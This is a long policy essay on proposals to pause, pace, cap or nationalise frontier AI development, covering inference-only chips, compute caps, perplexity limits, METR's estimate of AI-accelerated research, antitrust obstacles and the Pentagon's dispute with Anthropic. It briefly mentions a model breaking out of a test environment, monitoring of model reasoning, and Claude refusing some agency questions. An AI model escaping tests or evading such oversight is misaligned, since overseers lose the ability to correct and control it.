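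The United States and China would both have to join for the pause to last ten years. They would register their existing chips and check that owners used them only for inference, then phase them out as the new ones arrived. The plan doesn't depend on the two countries trusting each other, only on both wanting to pause if they could confirm that the other was doing so. Scientists could keep using some training-capable chips in internationally governed research centres, where they would have to declare their work.

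The new inference-only chips would take some engineering. Inference has two phases. The system first processes the user's whole prompt, then produces the answer a token at a time. Specialised chips increasingly handle the second phase, but AI Central's *Tools For The Job* reports that Nvidia's latest combined system still uses ordinary graphics processors for the first, and those can also train AI systems. Designers would need to replace them with chips that can't. This is probably possible, since Google designed its first AI chip for inference alone. But *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) recounts that Google had a training version in use a year after it announced that first chip in 2016. A capable design team could restore the ability to train, so inspectors would have to monitor what the factories made.

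#### The chips that already exist

For the first few years, data centres would mostly use chips that can train AI models. Inspectors could ask a company to record its inference work, then rerun a random sample on their own machines to see whether the answers matched. They would also have to account for any computing the company hadn't declared. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development.

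They would also miss some chips. If the world had 10 million H100-class chips and 1% were missing from the register, those 100,000 chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 145 days. Whoever had them would still need to bring them together, power them and keep the project secret, and would end up with a model on the scale of those from 2025. Fithian also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Cheating on a scale that would overtake the frontier therefore looks very difficult, at least at first.

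Elizabeth Lui supports work on these inference-only checks but warns, in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. Checking that a company's training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. With only the inference checks, governments could not supervise a partial restart and might have to keep the whole pause or give it up.

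#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Making the attempts is inference, which can use most of the computing, and a developer could do that part on inference-only chips. If it used 80% of a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the remaining work would need 40,000 training-capable chips instead of 200,000 over 72 days, which would make the run much easier to hide.

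Whether this would work depends on the design of the chip. The developer has to keep updating the model that makes the attempts, which is impossible if the model's weights are permanently built into the silicon. An inference-only chip that loaded its weights from memory would be much less secure, unless it could run only versions that a regulator had approved. Even the HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tune a model. A developer could use these to store some of what the model learned. The paper's claim that inference-only chips would prevent models from training their successors is therefore plausible for a chip that locks all its weights, including adapters, but not for every chip that a manufacturer might call inference-only.

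#### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing, and each one would weaken a pause enforced through hardware. If they halved the requirement every year, a run that now takes 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 5 × 10^23 after ten years, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in two weeks. Inspectors might never find that few chips, even if they could easily find 200,000.

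The halving is only an assumption. Progress might slow during a pause, because researchers need training chips to test their ideas. But companies already use models to help with AI research, and could keep doing so on inference-only chips. The article in Mint accepts that the length of the pause would depend on gains in training efficiency, and that cheating could become easier to hide. Scher and colleagues address this in their draft treaty by restricting the research itself. But research is harder for governments to track than chips, so ten years looks optimistic. The proposal is more convincing as a way to stop frontier AI from advancing for the first few years.

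### Limits on how companies use their chips

A compute cap is less drastic, because companies keep their chips and the law limits how they use them. The simplest kind applies to each training run, like the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. This leaves out experiments and inference, so some newer proposals cap all of a company's computing.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would let research continue on a smaller share of computing. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. The company would log every job its chips performed so that auditors could check the split.

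Such a cut would soon lose its effect if the company kept buying chips. If its total computing power tripled in the year after the cut, roughly as OpenAI's spending did in 2026, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, and its capability researchers would have nearly as much as before. Regulators would have to lower the share every year or limit the total as well.

The cut would also slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires several times as much computing as the last. If a step took ten times as much, a company that lost 70% of its research computing would fall back only about half a step. That might satisfy someone who wanted slower progress, but it would not come close to stopping it.

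Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limiting the models' performance instead. Developers would not cross common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), until they were better able to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike a compute cap, this would catch a developer who got a better model from the same chips. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it would help but prefer other methods, because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. A perplexity limit would also miss improvements made outside pre-training.

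California's report recommends that the state be able to cap the use of AI to do AI research once this creates a material risk of catastrophe, but advises against imposing a cap immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, the website of a campaign for faster action, calls for the cap now, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. At a minimum, the report would have developers disclose how much computing they use to automate their research, which officials would need to know to set a sensible cap.

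### Would a ban on new data centres slow frontier training?

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Much of the opposition to data centres is local, and it is often more about electricity bills, water and noise than superintelligence. If a town votes to keep a data centre out, the company can build it in the next county, and its training plans may hardly change.

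A national moratorium such as the one Sanders proposed in March would be harder to avoid, but it would leave existing sites running. Those sites already have far more than the 10,000 chips needed for a training run of 10^25 operations, and OpenAI trained Astra at one of them. A company could still move chips from customers to research, or replace old chips with faster ones in the same building. It could also build abroad, unless other countries had similar rules.

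A moratorium would have a greater effect after a few years. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Grok 4 in 2025, the largest training runs grew about 25-fold. Another increase of that size would take 5 million H100-class chips for 72 days, or a smaller number of faster chips, and the company would almost certainly need new buildings for them. A moratorium could delay a run like that by years. It would do much less to stop the next model, and a company short of chips could still take them from its customers before its researchers.

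## The case for slowing development without stopping it

People who favour pacing want frontier models to keep improving, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. They share many of the fears behind calls for a halt, but think a halt would give up too much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are too great to forgo, and developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

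Amodei now favours slowing development, but in his September essay he says the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers had little to study. He thinks current models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### From a letter to a draft framework

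The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatories and finds three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and the option to pace is a good way to deal with them. The letter doesn't argue for any of these claims in detail. People could sign it while disagreeing about when, or even whether, to use the tools.

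Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei compared an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement with the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit was barely possible. At that point Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae complained that this would let outsiders watch the company without slowing it down.

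The November essay went further, outlining a law with five elements that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Three of them (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators) would mainly show what a model can do and how its developer is handling it. The other two concern the pace of development. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and it could not train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

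Anthropic has also begun to slow its own development. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. It has delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone.

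A 14-day wait would do little to slow development at the present pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, or roughly one every 45 days. If each model depended entirely on the one before, the wait would stretch the cycle to 59 days. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But if AI ever cut the cycle to a week, the same wait would triple it. So a fixed wait mainly guards against a runaway loop. A wait of 60 to 90 days, however, could more than double even a 45-day cycle.

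OpenAI has raised similar ideas for longer. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development when necessary, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

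On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

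Altman and Brockman's first limit caps capability, while Amodei's waiting period limits speed. With only the cap, a company could approach it as fast as it liked. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) also notes that the OpenAI proposal has few details and no role for government.

IFP thinks "pacing" is too vague to be a policy, and proposes a version that would take effect only if research became dangerous. Analysts would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work, society's defences against misuse, or getting more use out of existing AI. Someone who doubts that automated research will ever become dangerous could accept this, since they would expect no company to reach the thresholds.

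Under IFP's plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP worries that jumps in hacking ability like the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos could happen every week or every day, leaving defenders no time to respond. But it hasn't yet said where the thresholds should be, and most of its 23 recommendations would prepare for that decision. One would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about what OpenAI spends on computing every 15 hours in 2026. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential, and its plan could fail because the analysis took too long.

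### What could a speed limit measure?

Computing is the easiest thing to count, but a limit on its growth could miss the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei. METR, the research organisation that examined the Hugging Face break-in, has also studied the pace of Anthropic's research. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which was getting more from its computing.

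A regulator could measure capability directly instead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, so a law could cap how many points a company's best model gained in a year. But tests tend to use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a model can get better at those without improving as much at ordinary work. A developer also learns the score only after training at least part of the model. If the score was too high, the regulator would have to restrict the model's use or delay the next one.

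Developers can track perplexity, the measure Pachocki prefers, during pre-training. A model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A lower number means better predictions. The table gives the log-perplexity values in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and press reports on it. The third column converts them to ordinary perplexity, assuming natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

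| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent internal model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| Expected range for future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki would let developers cross his proposed limit once they reached a milestone in monitoring, such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He has not proposed a number for the limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

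Perplexity would have missed most of the progress since 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, published in his AI newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In between, OpenAI made its models far more capable through post-training and reasoning. Pachocki concedes this weakness, and Mint's *Explained* lists others he admits, including the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. Near the lowest possible score, small drops in perplexity would also correspond to large gains in ability, so equal steps on the scale would not be equally safe.

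The last candidate, the share of AI research that AI does itself, comes closest to what Amodei fears but is hard to define. AI might write nearly all of a company's code while people still chose which experiments to run, and those choices might determine how fast the company progressed. A rule that counted tasks would give a routine correction the same weight as the design of a new training method. If the rule measured the effect on progress instead, someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

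### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR attempted that estimate at Anthropic between August and October, using confidential data and interviews with staff, and published it on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other sources of error, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

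METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If both numbers are right, Anthropic would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. A rule that kept AI out of AI research could therefore undo most of the acceleration, at least until the company found other ways to speed up.

People still ran the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even if the employees were right about their own work, they would still have to wait for experiments to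 finish.

One reason to doubt the headline figure is that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. IFP also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. But those tests covered released models, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that Anthropic's unreleased models account for much of the difference. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important evidence.

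They also depend on Anthropic for what they can read. The company used its own version of Epoch's index, supplied the scores and removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but it also gives Anthropic a convenient reason to protect its trade secrets.

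OpenAI also measures itself, using perplexity scores on a fixed sample of its own code that nobody outside the company can use to repeat the test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that these scores improved much faster in 2026, but that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. METR and OpenAI thus attribute the acceleration at the two companies to different main causes. Before applying one limit to both, a regulator would have to find out whether the companies really differ or are counting different things.

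A company can also set a threshold and then judge for itself whether it has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the point that its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

### What the SAFE AI Act would add

One clause of the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, a government body within the Commerce Department, set bounds on the growth of AI capabilities and require human oversight. CAISI could presumably change a bound as models changed, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. But it would first need a measure of capabilities that worked across companies, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. The clause also wouldn't require CAISI to act, so the Commerce Department could leave the power unused under an administration that wanted faster progress.

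Requiring human oversight would avoid some of the measurement problems. It would change little at first if people already direct the research, as METR found at Anthropic, but it would matter more once models began to run whole projects. CAISI would then have to decide how much a person must understand before approving the work, because a badly written rule would let an employee approve a thousand experiments a day without reading them.

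### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. In August, OpenAI suspended some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta's acceleration. Altman and Brockman say another pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore use up much of a lead.

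Coordinated pausing is meant to spread this burden. Companies would agree in advance on a trigger, such as a model crossing a danger threshold or breaking out of a test environment. If one company's model set off the trigger, all of them would stop similar work until they had dealt with the problem. No company would fall behind its competitors by reporting trouble, provided everyone kept to the agreement.

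An agreement between AI developers to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive might not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Customers and rivals who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can recover three times their losses.

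Amodei wants the government to grant an antitrust exemption, according to Infobae. Congress could pass a narrow one that covered safety information, thresholds and the timing of pauses, but not prices or customers. The Justice Department could also tell companies in advance that it didn't intend to sue over a particular plan, although this wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Or the government could use the Defense Production Act, which already protects some voluntary agreements made under government supervision. Federal officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. A compulsory speed limit would largely remove the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

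An exemption could still protect the leading companies from competition. Altman raised this himself in July, when Inc. Russia reports he wanted a way to slow down that wouldn't look like collusion or let the biggest developers shut out competitors. He also thought some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control in a few companies. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else write the terms of any exemption, though it doesn't make their warnings false.

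### Gaming the limits

Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that a law could make them hard for a reluctant company to game. In thezvi, he says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's safety law while keeping another for its real decisions. A company might also get around speed limits by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more capable", or by labelling capability research as safety research, which Anthropic's 14-day wait allows.

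To limit gaming, Pachocki proposes using several measurements together, and Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies. Both would help, because a company that hid its progress on one test would probably show it on another, and its computer logs should show whether researchers had used a new model during a waiting period. It would be harder to tell whether a project was really about safety, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more useful. Companies would probably still get away with some gaming, but a speed limit could slow progress somewhat even so, whereas a single successful evasion might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

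### Does a slower route end in the same place?

More fundamentally, supporters of a ban argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, slowing development so that one is built in 2030 instead of 2028 only postpones the disaster. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said no, his objection to a pause would not be mainly about China or other rivals.

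Amodei replies that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. On this view, extra time can reduce the danger as well as delay it.

How much time a slowdown gains depends on how close the danger is. Suppose a critical level of capability was two years away at Anthropic's old rate of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, the company would get there in just over a year, so returning to the old rate would gain about 11 months. If the critical level was only six months away at the old rate, the same slowdown would gain less than three months. Pacing therefore gains the most time if it starts early, when the evidence for it is weakest.

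Altman and Brockman come closer to meeting the objection, because they say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. Unlike a waiting period, which always ends, a capability threshold could turn slower development into a permanent halt if no developer ever met the safety conditions for crossing it. That would depend on who judged the safeguards, and whether they could keep refusing approval while the company's competitors were catching up.

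## The case for government ownership or command of frontier models

Pacing leaves frontier models with their private owners, who answer to investors. Supporters of state control think a technology that could decide wars shouldn't belong to a company, and want public officials to have the final say over what developers build and how anyone uses it. Some would have the state take over the companies to get that power, while others think emergency orders, contract terms or a government stake would be enough.

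### What counts as nationalisation?

In a full takeover, the state buys or seizes a company and runs it. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. According to a reply to their article, The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, they would treat those parts as countries already treat nuclear weapons and central banks. A DBS podcast description gives their reasons as public safety, strategic importance, fairness in distribution and a "common imperative". In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to keep.

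In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single government-led project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin and says it need not be "literal nationalization", but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts it as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AI as capable as people.

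The state can also command a company without owning it, by issuing emergency orders, setting terms in government contracts or imposing security rules. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, describes "different degrees of nationalization". The milder degrees are already visible. In July, Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that OpenAI had made changes during talks with the US government before going ahead with a release, and that Altman didn't say what they were.

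Finally, the state can hold shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, with voting rights. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government a 5% stake. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash (2026) favours small stakes with no say over management.

### Why put the state in charge?

A merged project could stop American companies from racing one another. Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best foreign one. If it delays a model by more than two months for safety work, it loses its lead at home. A project that included every American developer could delay for up to nine months without losing its lead. Aschenbrenner likewise says that the country may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing companies could do only by coordinating.

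But the people in charge could also use a merger to go faster. If three equal companies pooled their chips, the project would have three times the computing power of any one of them. If each step up in capability takes ten times the computing power, that would be worth about half a step.

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify the project. He doubts any private company could keep a model's weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in rooms built for classified material and guard the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories. Outsiders can't check this claim, but China has very likely tried.

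Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. State security would probably be better than what AI companies have now, but a merged project would also put every company's secrets in one place. The government can also require vetting and guards at a private company, as it does for defence contractors, so the security argument supports strict security rules better than it supports ownership.

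The concern about democratic control is harder to address with rules. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government's use of force, whereas the laboratories' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the senior officials of the government's AI project, because most of Congress, and even the vice-president, didn't know about the Manhattan Project. These restraints might not hold against a government with the only superintelligence, which is a separate and serious problem.

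### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Supporters of nationalisation rely heavily on a comparison with nuclear technology. After the Second World War, Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on the production of nuclear material. From 1954 it let private companies build power reactors under licence, but it never let them own nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with military uses reserved for the state and civilian ones returning to private companies once the danger has passed. He points out that Boeing built bombers for the government before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

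The Business Times objects that officials can restrict access to uranium but not to software and know-how, which have already spread to researchers and laptops around the world. That is true of existing models, but the objection is weaker for future ones because inspectors can look for the chips needed to train them, much as they look for enrichment plants. The article concedes that the nuclear comparison "holds some water" for the most capable models. The comparison makes little sense for the thousands of small companies that build applications on top of them.

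An important difference between nuclear weapons and AI models is that a model's weights can be copied. A stolen warhead would be missing from the stockpile and would give the thief's government only one weapon, but a thief who copies weights may leave no trace and can run as many copies as his chips allow. State control of AI would therefore have to be stricter than state control of nuclear weapons to give the same protection.

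The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is less than OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. It also had no customers, whereas OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). A government that took over OpenAI would take charge of a mass-market service as well as a weapons programme, and would have to decide whether to keep the service running.

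Electricity may be a better comparison. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments mostly remain customers of the companies that produce them. They do so because no steel supplier can threaten the state. A state would be foolish to remain an ordinary customer of a company whose model could defeat an army by itself, but nationalising models would be an expensive mistake if they turn out to be more like very good computing. The choice of comparison therefore depends on a forecast of how powerful AI will become.

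### What US law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how these powers could produce a single national project without changing who owns the companies. The president would direct chips and data centres to the government's project. If that used up the computing power needed for frontier training, no one else could train a frontier model.

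The Act gives the government less clear authority to tell a developer what to build. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Officials could probably get priority access to an existing model, but a company would have a good case for refusing to train a new one to their specification. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers expire unless Congress renews them.

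A president who went beyond the Act would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. In a concurring opinion that later courts have followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.

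An order to seize OpenAI without a new law would look very much like Truman's 1952 order to seize the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down. An order for priority access to its models would be much more likely to survive in court if it stayed within the Defense Production Act. Congress could also pass a law authorising a takeover, and would have to fund one in any case.

Government ownership would need money because the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally award the market value at the time of the taking. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause, so the government might have to pay for a copy of a model's weights even if the company kept the original. Temporary control can cost money too. In 1951 the Court made the government cover a coal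 company's losses from a period of wartime control. A regulation that only lowers a company's profits usually requires no payment unless its effects are very severe, so officials have a strong financial reason to prefer command to ownership.

### What the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed

In 2026 the Defense Department tried to command an AI company without owning it. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract, worth $200 million according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company wouldn't drop those limits. According to Lawfare, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it cooperate, but within days the administration had apparently chosen a different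 approach. It declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label it normally applies to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that the Pentagon had illegally punished it for "arrogance". In *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) she noted that Hegseth had contradicted himself by threatening to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and then calling the company a danger a few days later.

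In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other ban by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority didn't think the government had to show hostile intent. Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling.

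The government could hurt Anthropic but couldn't make it comply. The contract was worth about 0.25% of the company's annualised December sales, which the German financial site onvista puts at more than $80 billion. The ban also reaches defence contractors that use Claude, so the full cost was higher, but investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. The Pentagon lost a model it had wanted. A company that depended on government work would have found it much harder to refuse. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies may now use the same power against other American suppliers whose limits obstruct their work.

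The dispute should also worry anyone who supports state control on safety grounds, because the officials in command wanted fewer limits on the model than its owner did.

### What would the companies cost?

Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, its value rose to $2.01 trillion when trading opened and ended the day at about $1.75 trillion. Exame put it at about $1.4 trillion on 1 December, and onvista put it at just over $1.6 trillion on 4 December.

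OpenAI has no public share price, but investors valued it at $852 billion in its last completed funding round. In September it hoped for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it is now trying to raise up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the first part of that round in early November, but Exame found in December that the company was having trouble completing it.

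The table uses $1.25 trillion for OpenAI and $1.6 trillion for Anthropic, and divides each total among 340 million Americans.

| Purchase | Price | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $3,700 |
| All of Anthropic | $1.6 trillion | $4,700 |
| All of both | $2.85 trillion | $8,400 |
| Half of both | $1.43 trillion | $4,200 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $180 |

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic would cost close to three times the annual US defence budget, and the government and the shareholders would argue about the price. A court could value OpenAI at $852 billion or $1.25 trillion, depending on which funding round it used. Anthropic's market value changed by about $600 billion within two weeks of its listing.

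The buyer would also take over the companies' bills. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and onvista puts OpenAI's payment obligations up to 2030 at $750 billion. A state project would need much of that computing anyway. But OpenAI also had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and the Treasury would have to cover such losses from the first day.

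Even after this spending, the government wouldn't own Google's or Meta's models. Each AI business is part of a much larger company, so a buyer would have to separate it or buy the whole company. Buying only two developers would not end the commercial race, and ending it was one of the main reasons to buy them.

The government could buy the companies for less if investors abandoned them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the state should then step in and run the models for democratic purposes instead of profit. But this could also rescue investors from a bad bet. Alex Karp, who heads the software company Palantir, suspects that some of the companies want a rescue. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports his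 claim that they talk about government intervention in order to shift their legal liabilities, including those for copyright, onto the state. Palantir sells AI software to governments, so Karp isn't a neutral observer.

### Could the public own a share instead?

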